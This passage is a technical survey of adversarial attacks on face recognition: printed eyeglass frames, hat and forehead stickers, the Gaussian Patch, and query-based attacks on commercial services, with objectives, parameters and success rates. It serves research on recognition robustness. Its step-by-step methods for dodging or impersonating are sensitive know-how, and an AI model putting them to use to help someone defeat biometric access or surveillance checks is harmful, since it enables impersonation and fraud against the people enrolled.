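A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Let x + r be the photograph with the patterned frames r on the face. An impersonator looks for the pattern that minimises L(x + r, t), where t is the target. A dodger looks for the pattern that maximises L(x + r, c), where c is his own identity, which is the same as minimising −L(x + r, c).

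A pattern computed from one photograph may depend on incidental details of that photograph, such as a shadow or a slight smile. The program therefore sums the loss over a set X of photographs of the wearer and searches for one pattern that works on all of them.

Glasses also move on the face, so in every round the program shifts the frames by up to three pixels horizontally or vertically and rotates them by up to four degrees. A pattern that works in only one exact position scores badly, and later rounds replace it.

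Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, gave this idea a general form, which they called expectation over transformation. The attacker first describes what may happen to the pattern on its way to the network, such as rotation, scaling, a change of light or camera noise, as a probability distribution T over transformations. The program then looks for the pattern with the lowest average loss:

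minimise over r: E[ L(τ(x + r), t) ], with τ drawn at random from T

Computing the exact average is impractical, so the program estimates it at each step from a new random sample of transformations. The shifts and turns of the 2016 frames are a simple case, in which T contains only small movements. Athalye and colleagues also added a penalty for visible differences from the original image, which is unnecessary in an attack with glasses because the glasses are in plain view.

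Athalye and colleagues ran their demonstrations on an ordinary image classifier. They took 100 photographs of a 3D-printed turtle from many viewpoints, and the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of them and a turtle in only 2. It labelled a printed baseball an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs. They observed that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the object. An attacker using eyeglass frames can make only limited changes, because the area of the frames is fixed.

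Total variation keeps the pattern smooth. It adds up the differences between each pixel of the pattern and its neighbours below and to the right:

TV(r) = Σ √( (r_{i,j} − r_{i+1,j})² + (r_{i,j} − r_{i,j+1})² )

Total variation is zero for frames in a single colour and very high for a fine checkerboard. Cameras blur sharp differences between adjacent pixels, so they capture smooth patterns more accurately. Smooth patterns also look more natural.

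Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, argued that an attacker who displays the pattern on a phone instead of printing it could drop this term. They tested patterns made with and without the term on a commercial camera. Five volunteers each tried five patterns of each kind five times, for 125 trials per kind. Dodging succeeded in 56% of trials with the term and 48% without it. The difference of ten trials could easily be chance, but it gives no reason to leave the term out.

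The non-printability score deals with colour. Printers can reproduce only some of the colours that a screen can show. The team printed a palette, photographed it, and reduced the more than 10,000 colours in the photograph to a representative set P of 30. The score of a pixel with colour q is the product of its distances from all of them:

NPS(q) = |q − p₁| × |q − p₂| × … × |q − p₃₀|

If q equals any printable colour, one factor is zero, so the product is zero. The score for the frames is the sum of these products over their pixels. Printers also reproduce printable colours inaccurately, so the team recorded the colour that each requested colour produced. Before printing, they replaced every colour in the pattern with the request whose printed result was closest to it.

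For an impersonator, the full objective is

minimise over r: Σ L(x + r, t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r), summing over all photographs x in X

and a dodger replaces L(x + r, t) with −L(x + r, c). The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set how much smoothness and printability count against fooling the network. The team used 0.15 and 0.25, which worked well, although the computing time prevented a broad search for better values. With about 30 photographs, 300 rounds took some 4.4 hours on a laptop. Printing a pair of frames on glossy paper cost about 22 cents.

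### Three wearers in a windowless room

Three of the researchers wore the frames. The celebrity network could not recognise these three people, so the team built two new networks on top of its first 37 layers. One recognised ten people, five from the laboratory and five celebrities. The other recognised 143 people, the three wearers and 140 celebrities. The team trained each network on about 40 photographs per person. On new photographs, the first was right 97.43% of the time and the second 96.75%.

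The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows. They kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. In the first of five sessions, the team photographed them without the frames to compute the patterns. In the other four, each wearer tried dodging and impersonation against both networks. The team chose the impersonation targets at random and took 30 to 50 photographs of each person per session.

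| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Target | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Man, 41 | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 people | Woman, 24 | 97.22% | The male author aged 24 | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | Man, 24 | 80.00% (larger frames) | Clive Owen | 16.13% (larger frames) | 0% |
| 143 people | Man, 41 | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
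| 143 people | Woman, 24 | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 people | Man, 24 | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

With frames of the normal size, the younger man did not dodge the ten-person network in any photograph, which the 80% figure does not reflect. He was the only person in the network's training set who wore glasses, and Sharif and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate glasses with him. He succeeded only after they enlarged the frames to cover 10% of the image, which also made them more conspicuous.

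The success rate of impersonation depended heavily on the target. The woman passed for her male colleague in 88% of photographs but for Colin Powell in only about one in six. The team pointed out that a one-in-six success rate may be enough to get through a door that allows unlimited attempts, but not one that locks after a few failures.

Without a threshold, the network's most probable identity counts as its answer, even when the probability is low. The team therefore recalculated the success rates, requiring a probability of at least 0.85 for the ten-person network and 0.90 for the larger one. The older man's success rate at impersonating Milla Jovovich fell from 87.87% (29 of 33 photographs) to 48.48% (16 of 33). The two weakest impersonations fell to zero, so unlimited attempts would probably not have helped those wearers. The two that had succeeded every time stayed at 100%. The average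 success rate across all six pairs fell from 68% to 54%.

### The limits of a small closed set

These percentages come from closed-set networks, which always pick someone from a fixed set of 10 or 143 people. To avoid recognition, a wearer needed only one of the others to get a higher score than he did, even if he looked little like that person.

The probabilities also depend on how many people are enrolled. For example, if a pair of frames gave the target a score three points above everyone else's (an invented figure), the target's probability would be exp(3) / (exp(3) + 9), or 0.69, in a set of ten people, but only 0.12 in a set of 143. The same face with the same frames would pass a threshold of 0.5 in the smaller set but not in the larger one. The cosine similarity between two embeddings does not change when other people enrol, so a probability of 0.85 in the 2016 tests cannot be converted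 to a cosine similarity.

The thresholds were also lax by current standards. At a threshold of 0.90, the 143-person network wrongly accepted 4 in 1,000 impostors, whereas high-security systems aim for one in a million. When the team tried to eliminate false acceptances, the share of genuine users the network accepted fell from 92.01% to 41.42%, which made it unusable. The ten-person network had no false acceptances at 0.85, but its test set was too small to show how rare they are. The results therefore don't show how the frames would perform at a strict threshold.

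In later digital tests by Tong and colleagues, frames computed without any knowledge of the target dodged open-set matchers more often than closed-set ones, so a closed set does not favour the attacker in every way. The 2016 results are better evidence that a printed pattern can still work when photographed than of how often it would defeat a particular system.

The sample was also small, with three people wearing the frames. Photographs from one session share the same light, distance and print, so 33 of them are much less informative than 33 separate encounters. Sharif and colleagues warned that an attacker cannot control the lighting or distance at a street camera.

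### Frames that imitate real designs

The 2016 patterns were smooth and printable, but they did not look much like frames sold by an optician. Because no formula defines what makes glasses look ordinary, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues trained a neural network on examples of real frames, a method they called adversarial generative nets (*A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, 2019, first posted in 2018).

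It extends the generative adversarial network, the technique behind some of the morphs described earlier, from two networks to three. Here the generator, G, turns 25 random numbers into a picture of eyeglass frames, and the discriminator, D, compares the results with real designs. The third is the face recognition network under attack, whose weights stay fixed. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and adjusting the generator to minimise

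Σ log(1 − D(G(z))) − κ · Σ F(x + G(z))

where z is the list of random numbers. The left-hand sum is low when the discriminator takes the generated frames for real ones. F is high when the frames fool the face recognition network. For dodging, F is the combined probability of everyone else minus the wearer's own. For impersonation, it is the target's probability minus that of everyone else. In practice the team gave realism a quarter of the weight and fooling the network three quarters. They also limited the attack to one pass through the training designs, because longer runs produced conspicuous frames.

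The researchers ran 430 image searches to collect designs and downloaded 26,520 pictures, some of which showed cups, vases or company logos. A classifier kept 8,340 pictures of glasses on a white background. Software then transferred the colours and textures onto one standard frame shape, twice for each picture, which made 16,680 training examples. The researchers also moved every colour into their printer's range, so the generator learned from printable designs and the method did not need a separate non-printability term.

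### Stronger networks and a moving head

The 2019 paper reports attacks on four networks. Two used the same design as in 2016, and two used the much smaller OpenFace design, meant for phones and other small devices. For each design, one version recognised 10 people and the other 143.

Before the attacks, the team added generated glasses with no attack computed into them to test photographs. The two networks of the 2016 design misidentified people wearing these glasses in 7.81% of cases with 10 identities and 26.87% with 143. The team suspected this was because some people had no training photographs with glasses. These errors weaken the 2016 dodging results somewhat, since the control photographs in that test showed faces without glasses. Some of the success against 143 identities may have come from wearing glasses of any kind.

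Sharif and colleagues then trained all four networks to resist the attack by adding photographs with generated glasses to the training data. The error from harmless glasses fell to 3% and 5% for the two networks of the 2016 design, but remained at 14% and 22% for the two OpenFace networks. Even without an attack, the larger OpenFace network was only 86% accurate.

In the physical tests, the same three people wore 3D-printed glasses with green tracking dots. The software used the dots to fit each generated pattern to the angle of the glasses in 45 photographs of each person. This is expectation over transformation with measured head positions instead of random shifts. The team then printed the best of 48 generated patterns, filmed the wearers moving their heads up and down, from side to side and in a circle, and tested about 75 video frames per attack.

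With the new method, dodging succeeded in 81% to 100% of video frames, with an average of 97%. The 2016 method averaged 67% against the same hardened networks. Nearly all of that difference comes from the younger man, who had needed larger eyeglass frames in 2016. His average rose from 9% with the old method to 95% with the new one, while the average for the other two wearers rose from 95% to 99%.

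Impersonation succeeded in 68% of video frames on average, compared with 31% for the 2016 method, but the rate ranged from 3% to 100%. When an impersonation failed, often because the pattern contained colours too extreme to print, the team drew another target at random. The 12 results took 22 targets, so the average success rate would be lower for wearers who had to impersonate one particular person. With thresholds applied, 4 of the 12 impersonations failed in every video frame, while the other 8 still succeeded in more than a fifth of frames.

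The team measured how the printed colours changed with brightness and built this into the training. They varied the light between about 110 and 850 lux, roughly from a dim corridor to a bright shop, and tested 40 video frames per attack. At levels above the dimmest, dodging succeeded 96% of the time on average and impersonation 61%. Without the lighting model, the younger man's dodging rate fell from 88% to 40%, though with only four networks to compare, the drop was marginally statistically significant.

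A statistical analysis of all the images found that turning the head 10 degrees away from the camera roughly halved the odds of success on the networks of the 2016 design. Tilting the head up or down by the same amount roughly tripled the odds on OpenFace. Patterns with colours that were harder to print did significantly worse, which supports the reasoning behind the 2016 non-printability score.

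### Sharing frames and switching networks

The generator can also learn universal patterns from photographs of many people. For large groups, the team sorted people into clusters of ten with similar faces and trained one generator per cluster, because a single generator for everyone tended to produce patterns that looked nothing like real glasses. With training photographs of 100 people, ten frames were enough for 92% of the remaining people to dodge one 143-person network and for 94% to dodge the other. These tests were digital. The team also counted a person as successful if any of the ten frames worked, so a real wearer would have to know which pair to put on.

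Some patterns worked on a network they were not designed for. In video frames from the tests where people wore the glasses, dodging patterns made for the 2016 design also fooled OpenFace 44% to 52% of the time. Patterns made for OpenFace fooled the 2016 design 20% to 28% of the time. OpenFace's weakness against harmless glasses probably explains part of the higher figure.

### How natural the frames looked

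To test whether the frames would attract attention, Sharif and colleagues recruited 301 people in the United States. Each saw 15 real designs and 15 attack designs in random order and labelled every one as real or made by an algorithm. The designs differed only in colouring.

Participants judged 61% of the real designs to be real. Among patterns from the worn tests, they judged 45% of those made with the new method and 34% of those made with the 2016 method to be real. The most convincing 14% of the new printed patterns were judged real as often as the more convincing half of the real designs. An attacker who can generate many patterns can choose one of the most convincing, although it may not be the most effective.

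The participants looked at pictures of frames, knowing that some came from an algorithm. A guard who sees someone wearing the glasses has other clues, such as paper stuck to the front, but usually has no reason to look for them. The study did not test how the extra clues or the lack of suspicion would affect detection.

### Later frames and newer matchers

Most later work moved to other objects. In Wang and colleagues' table of attacks up to 2024, six methods use glasses and 13 use stickers. Wei and colleagues say researchers moved to larger patches because the frames have a small area. According to Wang and colleagues, the paper on AdvHat, a sticker worn on a hat, also showed that the 2016 frames were not effective against state-of-the-art matchers.

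Frames remained useful as a standard test. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019), for example, reused the 2016 shape to test defences. In newer attacks, Cai and colleagues also generated frames with a generative adversarial network, and Cohen and colleagues adapted frames to near-infrared cameras. A group led by Singh combined patterned frames with faint noise over the rest of the face. Printing that noise presents the same difficulty as printing the invisible changes of 2016.

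Singh, Momiyama and colleagues (2021) also addressed changes in lighting in *On Brightness Agnostic Adversarial Examples Against Face Recognition Systems*, using four newer matchers. They trained all four with the ArcFace loss, which pushes embeddings of different people apart by a fixed angular margin. Their method varies the brightness of the frames and of random rectangles in the image while computing the pattern. Large changes at the start make a good pattern hard to find, so the program begins with none and increases them as the attack improves, an approach called curriculum learning.

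In digital tests, they made 100 attacked images for each setting and applied 100 random brightness changes to each. With full access to the matcher, an ordinary attack with frames achieved dodging rates of 42–63%, depending on the matcher, and the new method achieved 53–78%. Impersonation rates rose from 29–44% to 45–60%. These figures are well below the near-perfect digital results of 2016, but the brightness changes made the test harder, so the newer matchers may account for only part of the difference. The paper does not give the false match rate at which it counted successes.

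The frames worked much less well on matchers other than the one they were computed on. When Singh and colleagues tested them on two others, dodging succeeded in 13% to 45% of cases and impersonation in 8% to 21%. Handling brightness better made little difference to impersonation in these tests. The team also printed the attacked images at nine brightness levels and photographed the prints from several angles. Mean success with frames was about 40% higher than with the ordinary attack. Photographing a print tests the effects of ink, light and camera, but a flat picture does not reproduce how glasses sit on a moving head.

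More recent tests on people have used other surfaces, including the phone screen of Leonenkova and colleagues and a forehead patch. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025), ten people wore the patch while walking towards a camera, and indoors an ArcFace matcher misidentified them in 63.4% of video frames. The matcher searched the LFW photographs, which show more than 5,000 people, a far more demanding task than choosing among ten or 143 people. But the test appears to count a success whenever a stranger's photograph outscores the wearer's own, as in 2016. A watchlist system with a threshold might still have recognised some of those wearers or raised no alarm at all.

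## Stickers on hats and foreheads, from 2019

The 2016 eyeglass frames were designed to attack networks that could only choose among a fixed set of people. By 2019 the strongest public matchers compared embeddings instead, so a pattern had to change a similarity score. Researchers in Moscow computed printed patterns against one of these matchers, ArcFace, and placed them on the forehead rather than around the eyes.

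### Training with an angular margin

Developers train a matcher such as ArcFace as a classifier first. Each person in the training data has a centre, which is a direction in the space of embeddings, and the network learns to put that person's photographs near it. In ordinary training, a photograph only has to be closer to its own centre than to anyone else's. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, argued that this separates the people in the training data but is not enough to tell apart people the network has never seen. They made the task harder by adding a fixed margin m to the angle θ between a photograph and its own centre:

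L = −log( exp(s · cos(θ + m)) / (exp(s · cos(θ + m)) + Σ exp(s · cos θ_j)) )

The θ_j are the angles to the other centres, s is a scaling constant of 64, and the margin m is 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. Suppose a photograph lies 40 degrees from its own centre and 65 degrees from the only other centre. Without the margin, the loss is almost zero and training leaves the photograph where it is. With the margin, the formula treats the 40 degrees as 69 and the loss rises to about 3.8, so training keeps moving the photograph towards its centre until the angle is below about 36 degrees.

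After training, the developers discard the centres and keep the part of the network that turns a face into 512 numbers. Two related matchers, both targets of the attacks below, apply the margin differently. SphereFace multiplies the angle, and CosFace subtracts a constant from the cosine.

An attack on such a matcher lowers or raises a cosine similarity directly, instead of shifting a list of probabilities as the 2016 frames did.

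### AdvHat

In *ADVHAT*, Komkov and Petiushko (2019) used full access to ArcFace to attack it with a rectangular colour print stuck to the front of a hat. A rectangle is easier to cut out than eyeglass frames, but paper on a hat bends and tilts, so they had to predict how it would look on camera.

Their program bends the sticker over a parabolic cylinder, a surface whose cross-section is the curve z = a · x². Paper doesn't stretch, so a point at distance x from the middle of the flat sticker must still be at distance x when measured along the curve. Its new sideways position x′ therefore satisfies

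x = ∫₀^x′ √(1 + 4a²t²) dt

If a is 0.05 per centimetre (an invented value), the edge of an 18-centimetre sticker moves from 9 to about 8.2 centimetres from the middle and sits 3.3 centimetres further back. The program then tilts the bent sticker to follow the slope of the hat and projects it onto a photograph of the wearer.

This photograph measures 600 by 600 pixels. Only afterwards does the program align it and shrink it to the 112 by 112 pixels that ArcFace accepts. Shrinking mixes neighbouring pixels, so a sticker pasted directly onto the small image would have different colours along its edges from a real one. In each round, the program slightly varies the curvature, tilt and position, an application of expectation over transformation, and adjusts the sticker to minimise

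cos(e_x, e_a) + 0.0001 · TV

where e_x is the embedding of the face with the sticker, e_a that of the wearer's reference photograph, and TV the sticker's total variation. Komkov and Petiushko left out the non-printability score because it made no difference in their experiments.

The sticker worked better the lower it sat. When the program could move the sticker anywhere above the eyes, the program always moved it down towards them, so the volunteers wore the hat pulled down to their eyes. Many of the finished stickers seem to show a pair of raised eyebrows.

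Ten people aged 5 to 36 tested the stickers. Each had their own sticker and posed for one photograph, taken from the front in even light. Komkov and Petiushko scored its similarity to a reference photograph of the wearer, then compared that score with the score for a photograph in the hat alone. For eight of the ten, the sticker lowered the score by more than 0.5, and only one person still scored above 0.2. The drops were smaller for the two children, aged 5 and 8, whose scores in the hat alone were already lower. For almost every wearer, the photograph with the sticker matched at least one of 1,000 strangers from a public photograph collection better than it matched the wearer's own reference photograph.

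Komkov and Petiushko deliberately gave no success rate, because it would depend on the threshold. On one public identification benchmark, ArcFace's threshold ranged from 0.328, when the system was allowed to wrongly accept one stranger in ten, to 0.823, when it was allowed to accept only one in 1,000. If a sticker lowered someone's score from 0.70 in a plain hat to 0.15, it would count as a successful dodge at 0.328, but crediting the sticker at 0.823 would be misleading because the system would have rejected the person without it. Still, at least nine of the ten wearers scored under 0.2 with the sticker, which is below even the lowest of these thresholds, so they would have gone unrecognised.

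Four of the ten then wore the same stickers in 11 further conditions, eight with the head tilted or turned and three with different lighting. Scores rose, but the attack still worked. It was strongest when the wearer leaned forward, which shows the camera more of the sticker, and weakened steadily as the wearer raised their head. Komkov and Petiushko cautioned that four people are too few for a firm conclusion.

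They also ran the photographs of all ten wearers through other public matchers with different designs and training data. The stickers lowered these matchers' scores too, though by less.

### Fitting patches with a chessboard

Petiushko also worked on a second attack on the same ArcFace model. In *On adversarial patches*, Pautov, Melnikov and colleagues (2019) tried patches on eyeglasses, the forehead and the nose. They measured how paper lies on a face instead of assuming that it curves like a parabola. The wearer put on a patch printed with a chessboard, and the team photographed it with the head at different angles and marked the corners of the squares. For each square, they worked out the transformation from flat paper to photograph, which the program then used to paste the pattern onto the face. They printed in grey because both the printer and the camera change colours.

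Two of the authors wore the patches and tried to impersonate other people. At the start, their photographs scored between 0.65 and 0.70 against their own references and below 0.30 against the targets' references.

| Patch | Photographs in the worn test | Mean score against the wearer | Mean score against the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses, 16.5 by 6.4 cm | 5 | 0.305 | 0.363 |
| Forehead, 14 by 5 cm | 3 | 0.323 | 0.391 |

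The nose patch worked in digital tests if it was at least six squares (about four centimetres) high, but it never worked when printed, even at larger sizes.

Both successful patches made the wearer look more like the target than like himself, which would fool a system that picks the best match. With AdvHat's thresholds, however, the targets' scores pass only at settings close to 0.328, where the system accepts one stranger in ten. The glasses' score against the target fell from 0.648 in the photographs used to compute the pattern to 0.451 in new digital photographs and 0.363 when worn.

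### Ordinary stickers in computed places

In *Adversarial Sticker*, Wei, Guo and Yu (2021) used ordinary decorative stickers instead of a computed pattern, so the attack does not depend on how accurately a printer reproduces a design. A program searched for the position and angle at which each sticker would make the matcher err. The stickers could go on the forehead, cheeks or chin but could not cover the eyes or mouth, so that they would not interfere with liveness detection.

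A test of every permitted position on 1,000 photographs from each of two public collections, LFW and CelebA, found that successful positions formed clusters on more than 96% of the faces where the sticker worked at all. The search takes advantage of this clustering. It starts with 120 random placements and improves them over up to 30 generations by combining placements and testing the immediate neighbours of the best ones. In a dodging attack, once another person's score comes close to the wearer's, the program switches to raising the other person's score.

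In digital tests with the best of three stickers, dodging succeeded on 76% of the 1,000 LFW photographs against FaceNet, 70% against CosFace and 64% against SphereFace. The search used about 480 to 630 queries per success. An exhaustive search of all positions and 30 angles reached 80%, 74% and 67%, so the faster search missed little. Impersonation succeeded on 30% to 51% of LFW photographs, depending on the sticker and matcher, but the target was always the easiest one, the person the matcher already ranked second.

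These tests used closed-set matchers, which had an added layer that chose among known people. When FaceNet compared embeddings instead, the same sticker's dodging rate fell from 76% to 44% on LFW, but only from 82% to 75% on CelebA.

Wei and colleagues also compared their stickers with AdvHat and the 2016 frames, whose patterns were computed on another model. AdvHat dodged the three matchers in 10% to 29% of cases, and the frames did so in 10% to 21%. The comparison favours the ordinary stickers, because their search could query the target hundreds of times, while the printed patterns were made without access to it.

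Nine volunteers wore stickers and turned their heads on video. FaceNet misidentified them in 93% to 98% of frames, and the other two matchers did so in 82% to 91%. When the search ignored the curvature of the face, the rates fell to between 33% and 60%. The attack succeeded more often with worn stickers than in digital tests, probably because the volunteers wore stickers only in positions that had already worked in simulation.

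A follow-up, *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2022), changed the pattern and its position together. In digital tests with a gallery of 5,752 people, averaged over three matchers and both aims, choosing only the position succeeded 39% of the time. Two methods that chose only the pattern succeeded 42% and 47% of the time, and choosing both together succeeded 66% of the time. The two choices depend on each other because a pattern computed for one part of the face worked only close to that spot. The pattern also tended to resemble the nearest facial feature, so a patch beside an eye looked rather like an eye.

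Researchers designed most later sticker attacks to lose less of their effect when printed or to transfer better to other models. Wang and colleagues describe PadvFace, which simulates the colour shifts of printer and camera, and several methods that use a generator to make patches look more like natural facial features. Other researchers compute one pattern against several surrogate models at once, as Leonenkova and colleagues did in 2026 with ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace.

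### The Gaussian Patch

In September 2025 Kaznacheev and colleagues, again including Petiushko, published a forehead patch made by a much simpler procedure. The Gaussian Patch is a universal, symmetrical grey pattern. The program that makes it needs only the similarity scores of a surrogate model, ArcFace, not its weights.

The program starts with a blank patch and two photographs, A and B, of the same person. In each round it generates 32 soft-edged ellipses, called Gaussian blobs, with random brightness, position, size and rotation. It adds each one separately to the left half of the current patch and mirrors the result onto the right half. It then rates each of the 32 candidates by adding up four similarities:

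L(P) = Σ sim(x with patch P, y), for x and y each taken from {A, B}

The candidate with the lowest total becomes the patch for the next round, even if it is slightly worse than the previous one. The program returns to a blank patch at regular intervals in case the search is stuck, but keeps a copy of the best patch so far. A full run takes 10,000 to 20,000 queries.

In digital tests on LFW, the patch dodged ArcFace in 80.7% of cases. The rate fell to 58.0% without the restarts, 65.4% without symmetry, and 70.1% with colour. Making the patch symmetric and grey helped, perhaps largely because it left the random search fewer possibilities to cover.

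In the ten-person video test, the wearers moved their heads by up to 15 degrees. The team reported that ArcFace misidentified them in 63.4% of frames indoors and 65.5% outdoors with the LFW photographs as the gallery, and in 66.6% indoors and 71.6% outdoors with CelebA. FaceNet, which was not used to make the patch, misidentified the wearers in 92% to 99% of frames.

The outdoor figures in Kaznacheev and colleagues' table need confirmation, because their limitations section says that they tested ten people in controlled indoor conditions and that outdoor lighting still needs study. They also concede that a guard would probably notice the patch.

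### Pattern or covered brow

All these attacks put something on or near the forehead, and covering that area can reduce a matcher's accuracy even without a computed pattern. *An Experimental Evaluation of Covariates Effects on Unconstrained Face Verification* (2018) found that accuracy fell sharply when the forehead was hidden in one or both photographs.

In *What makes you, you?* (2022), Ferrari, Serpentoni and colleagues replaced parts of faces with the same parts from other people, using four photographs each of 50 people. The celebrity network that the 2016 frames had attacked recognised 96% of the unaltered faces. It still recognised 92% with someone else's nose or mouth, but only 33% with someone else's eyes and eyebrows. The eye-and-eyebrow swap lowered the recognition rates of three newer matchers, which compared embeddings, from 85–90% to 61–63%. Because the eyes and eyebrows were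 swapped together, these results don't show how much the eyebrows alone mattered. People seem to rely on eyebrows too. In *The role of eyebrows in face recognition*, removing them from familiar faces hurt recognition significantly more than removing the eyes.

To separate the two effects, Kaznacheev and colleagues ran two controls, covering the same area with a plain rectangle and then with a piece of forehead from an unrelated person. The table gives the share of photograph pairs whose similarity fell below the matcher's threshold in digital tests.

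| Matcher and photographs | Plain rectangle | Another person's forehead | Gaussian Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, LFW | 2.3% | 5.7% | 80.7% |
| FaceNet, LFW | 15.9% | 68.2% | 86.4% |
| SphereFace, LFW | 29.4% | 58.1% | 98.9% |
| ArcFace, CelebA | 2.4% | 6.0% | 69.0% |
| FaceNet, CelebA | 23.8% | 64.3% | 86.9% |

The team did not state the number of pairs, but the samples were probably small, because the ArcFace and FaceNet percentages are exactly what 88 pairs from LFW and 84 from CelebA would produce. It is also somewhat unclear what the first control was, because the team calls it a grey rectangle in one place and a noise rectangle in another.

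Against ArcFace, almost all of the effect comes from the optimised pattern. Covering the forehead or pasting in a stranger's has little effect. Against FaceNet, a stranger's forehead is about four fifths as effective as the patch on LFW, and optimisation adds only 18 percentage points. The high transfer rate to FaceNet is therefore weaker evidence of a transferable pattern than it appears, because much cruder changes to the forehead also mislead FaceNet easily.

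The team also trimmed the patch from different sides. Removing the strip just above the eyebrows eliminated nearly all the effect, while removing the top made little difference. Trimming both removes part of the pattern and uncovers skin, but the plain rectangle's 2.3% suggests that losing the pattern matters more for ArcFace. Position still matters, because ArcFace is most sensitive to what appears next to the eyebrows.

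AdvHat measured its drops in similarity from photographs in which the hat already covered the forehead, so covering the forehead cannot explain them. Komkov and Petiushko also photographed each wearer with a blank white sticker, to fit the curve, but reported no similarity scores for it. Judging by the Gaussian Patch controls on ArcFace, a blank sticker would probably have had little effect. The starting scores of 0.65 to 0.70 reported by Pautov and colleagues seem to have been measured with a patch in place that the program had not yet optimised. If so, most of the fall to around 0.3 came from the pattern.

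On the LFW photographs where an ordinary sticker could work, the exhaustive search by Wei and colleagues tried more than 11,000 placements on average before finding one that did. A sticker placed at random would therefore rarely work, although the count may overstate how rare good positions are, because they cluster together and a systematic sweep can take a long time to reach the first. Between 24% and 29% of the successful stickers sat between the eyebrows, a large share for such a small area. When the 2022 method could also change the pattern, the share rose to between 43% and 58%, depending on the matcher.

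The video results for the Gaussian Patch cannot be broken down in the same way, because none of the ten volunteers wore a plain rectangle or a print of someone else's forehead. Repeating the test with those two controls would show how much of FaceNet's 92% to 99% depends on the computed pattern.

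## Attacks on commercial services without access to the model, 2016 to 2026

Researchers computed most of the frames and stickers described so far with a copy of the matcher on their own computers. Attackers have no such copy when they target the face recognition services that Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent and others sell over the internet. A customer uploads two photographs and gets back a similarity score, while the matcher stays on the company's machines.

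An attacker without access to the model must query the service or transfer an attack from surrogate models. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, divide query-based attacks by what the service returns. A score-based attack uses confidence scores, while a decision-based attack uses only the final answer, such as yes or no. A transfer attack needs no answers from the service, but the attacker can't tell whether the pattern works until they use it.

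In most tests on commercial services, researchers edit an image file and upload it. Wang and colleagues also describe physical tests, in which volunteers wear a printed item and researchers upload photographs of them to services such as Face++, Baidu and Tencent. Tests of complete products are rare. The survey cites 26 papers on tests in laboratory conditions and four on tests in uncontrolled conditions, where the targets included phones and a payment app. Other researchers have tested 3D masks against commercial liveness-detection services and patterns displayed on a phone screen against a commercial camera.

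### Three names and their scores

The 2016 paper on eyeglass frames includes a query attack on Face++, which at the time let customers upload labelled photographs and train their own recognition system. Sharif and colleagues uploaded the training photographs from their ten-person network, so the target was again a closed set of ten. For each query, Face++ returned the three most probable people with confidence scores, but it did not explain precisely what the scores meant. Each user could make 50,000 free queries a month.

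Dodging took almost no effort. Randomly coloured glasses, added digitally, worked immediately on several photographs, so the team concentrated on impersonation. They used particle swarm optimisation, a search method modelled on flocks of birds. The flock consisted of 25 candidate pairs of glasses, which started with smooth random colours. In each round, every candidate moved partly towards the best colours it had previously had and partly towards the best that any candidate had found, with some randomness. To compare candidates, the program computed

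f = rank × (top score / target's score)

If the target came third with a score of 10 and the leader had 60, f was 3 × (60 / 10) = 18. If the target came first, f was 1, its lowest value. If the target was not among the three names, the program set f to 50.

Under this last rule, if the target is missing from the top three for all 25 candidates, they all get 50, and the search has no basis for choosing among them. The team therefore used intermediate targets. The program first tried to impersonate the person in second place, which changed the names that appeared in the top three. When a new name appeared, that person became the next target, and the search restarted from the glasses that had produced the name. This continued until the real target appeared. The team allowed up to 15 searches of 50 rounds each.

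The attack succeeded in all 12 runs, three for each of four pairs of people. Two pairs were chosen at random, and two because the target was not in the original top three.

| Person in the photograph | Target | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Clive Owen | Man, 41 | 109 |
| Drew Barrymore | Woman, 24 | 134 |
| Woman, 33 | Man, 24 | 25 |
| Woman, 33 | Clive Owen | 59 |

The first round takes 25 queries, one per candidate, so the third pair's average of 25 suggests that in every run at least one of the random starting designs worked. The search was probably much easier with only ten people enrolled than it would be against a large gallery or a fixed threshold. The team never printed these glasses, and the search did not account for printable colours or head movement.

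### Searching with only yes or no

Many deployed systems reveal only whether they accepted a face. Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, designed a search that needs only this result. A small change to a rejected image almost always leads to another rejection, which doesn't show whether the change helped. The search therefore starts from an image that the system already accepts, which for impersonation is the victim's own photograph. It then alters this image step by step to look more like the attacker's photograph, keeping only changes that the system still accepts.

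Let x be the attacker's photograph and x\* the current image. Each new candidate is

x′ = x\* + z + μ · (x − x\*)

where z is random noise and μ sets how strongly the candidate moves towards x. The program keeps x′ if the system still accepts it and it is closer to x than before. Without the last term, the search would make hardly any progress. In a space with tens of thousands of dimensions, a random step is almost at right angles to the direction of x, so it rarely brings the image closer. Dong and colleagues proved that, without this pull, the chance of an improvement shrinks with the square of the number of dimensions.

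Three further measures reduce the number of queries. The program draws the noise on a coarse grid of 45 by 45 points and enlarges it to the full 112 by 112 pixels. In each step it changes only a twentieth of the grid values, choosing more often those that helped before. It also adjusts μ so that about one candidate in five succeeds. It raises μ when more succeed, because the steps are then too small, and lowers it when fewer do.

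Every image in this search fools the system by design, so success is measured by how much the result still differs from the attacker's photograph. The team ran impersonation tests against ArcFace with 500 pairs from LFW. After 1,000 queries, the average squared difference corresponded to about 12 brightness levels per pixel out of 255. After 10,000 queries, it corresponded to under 2, too faint to notice. An older method, the boundary attack, was still at about 9 levels after 10,000 queries but nearly matched the newer method after 100,000.

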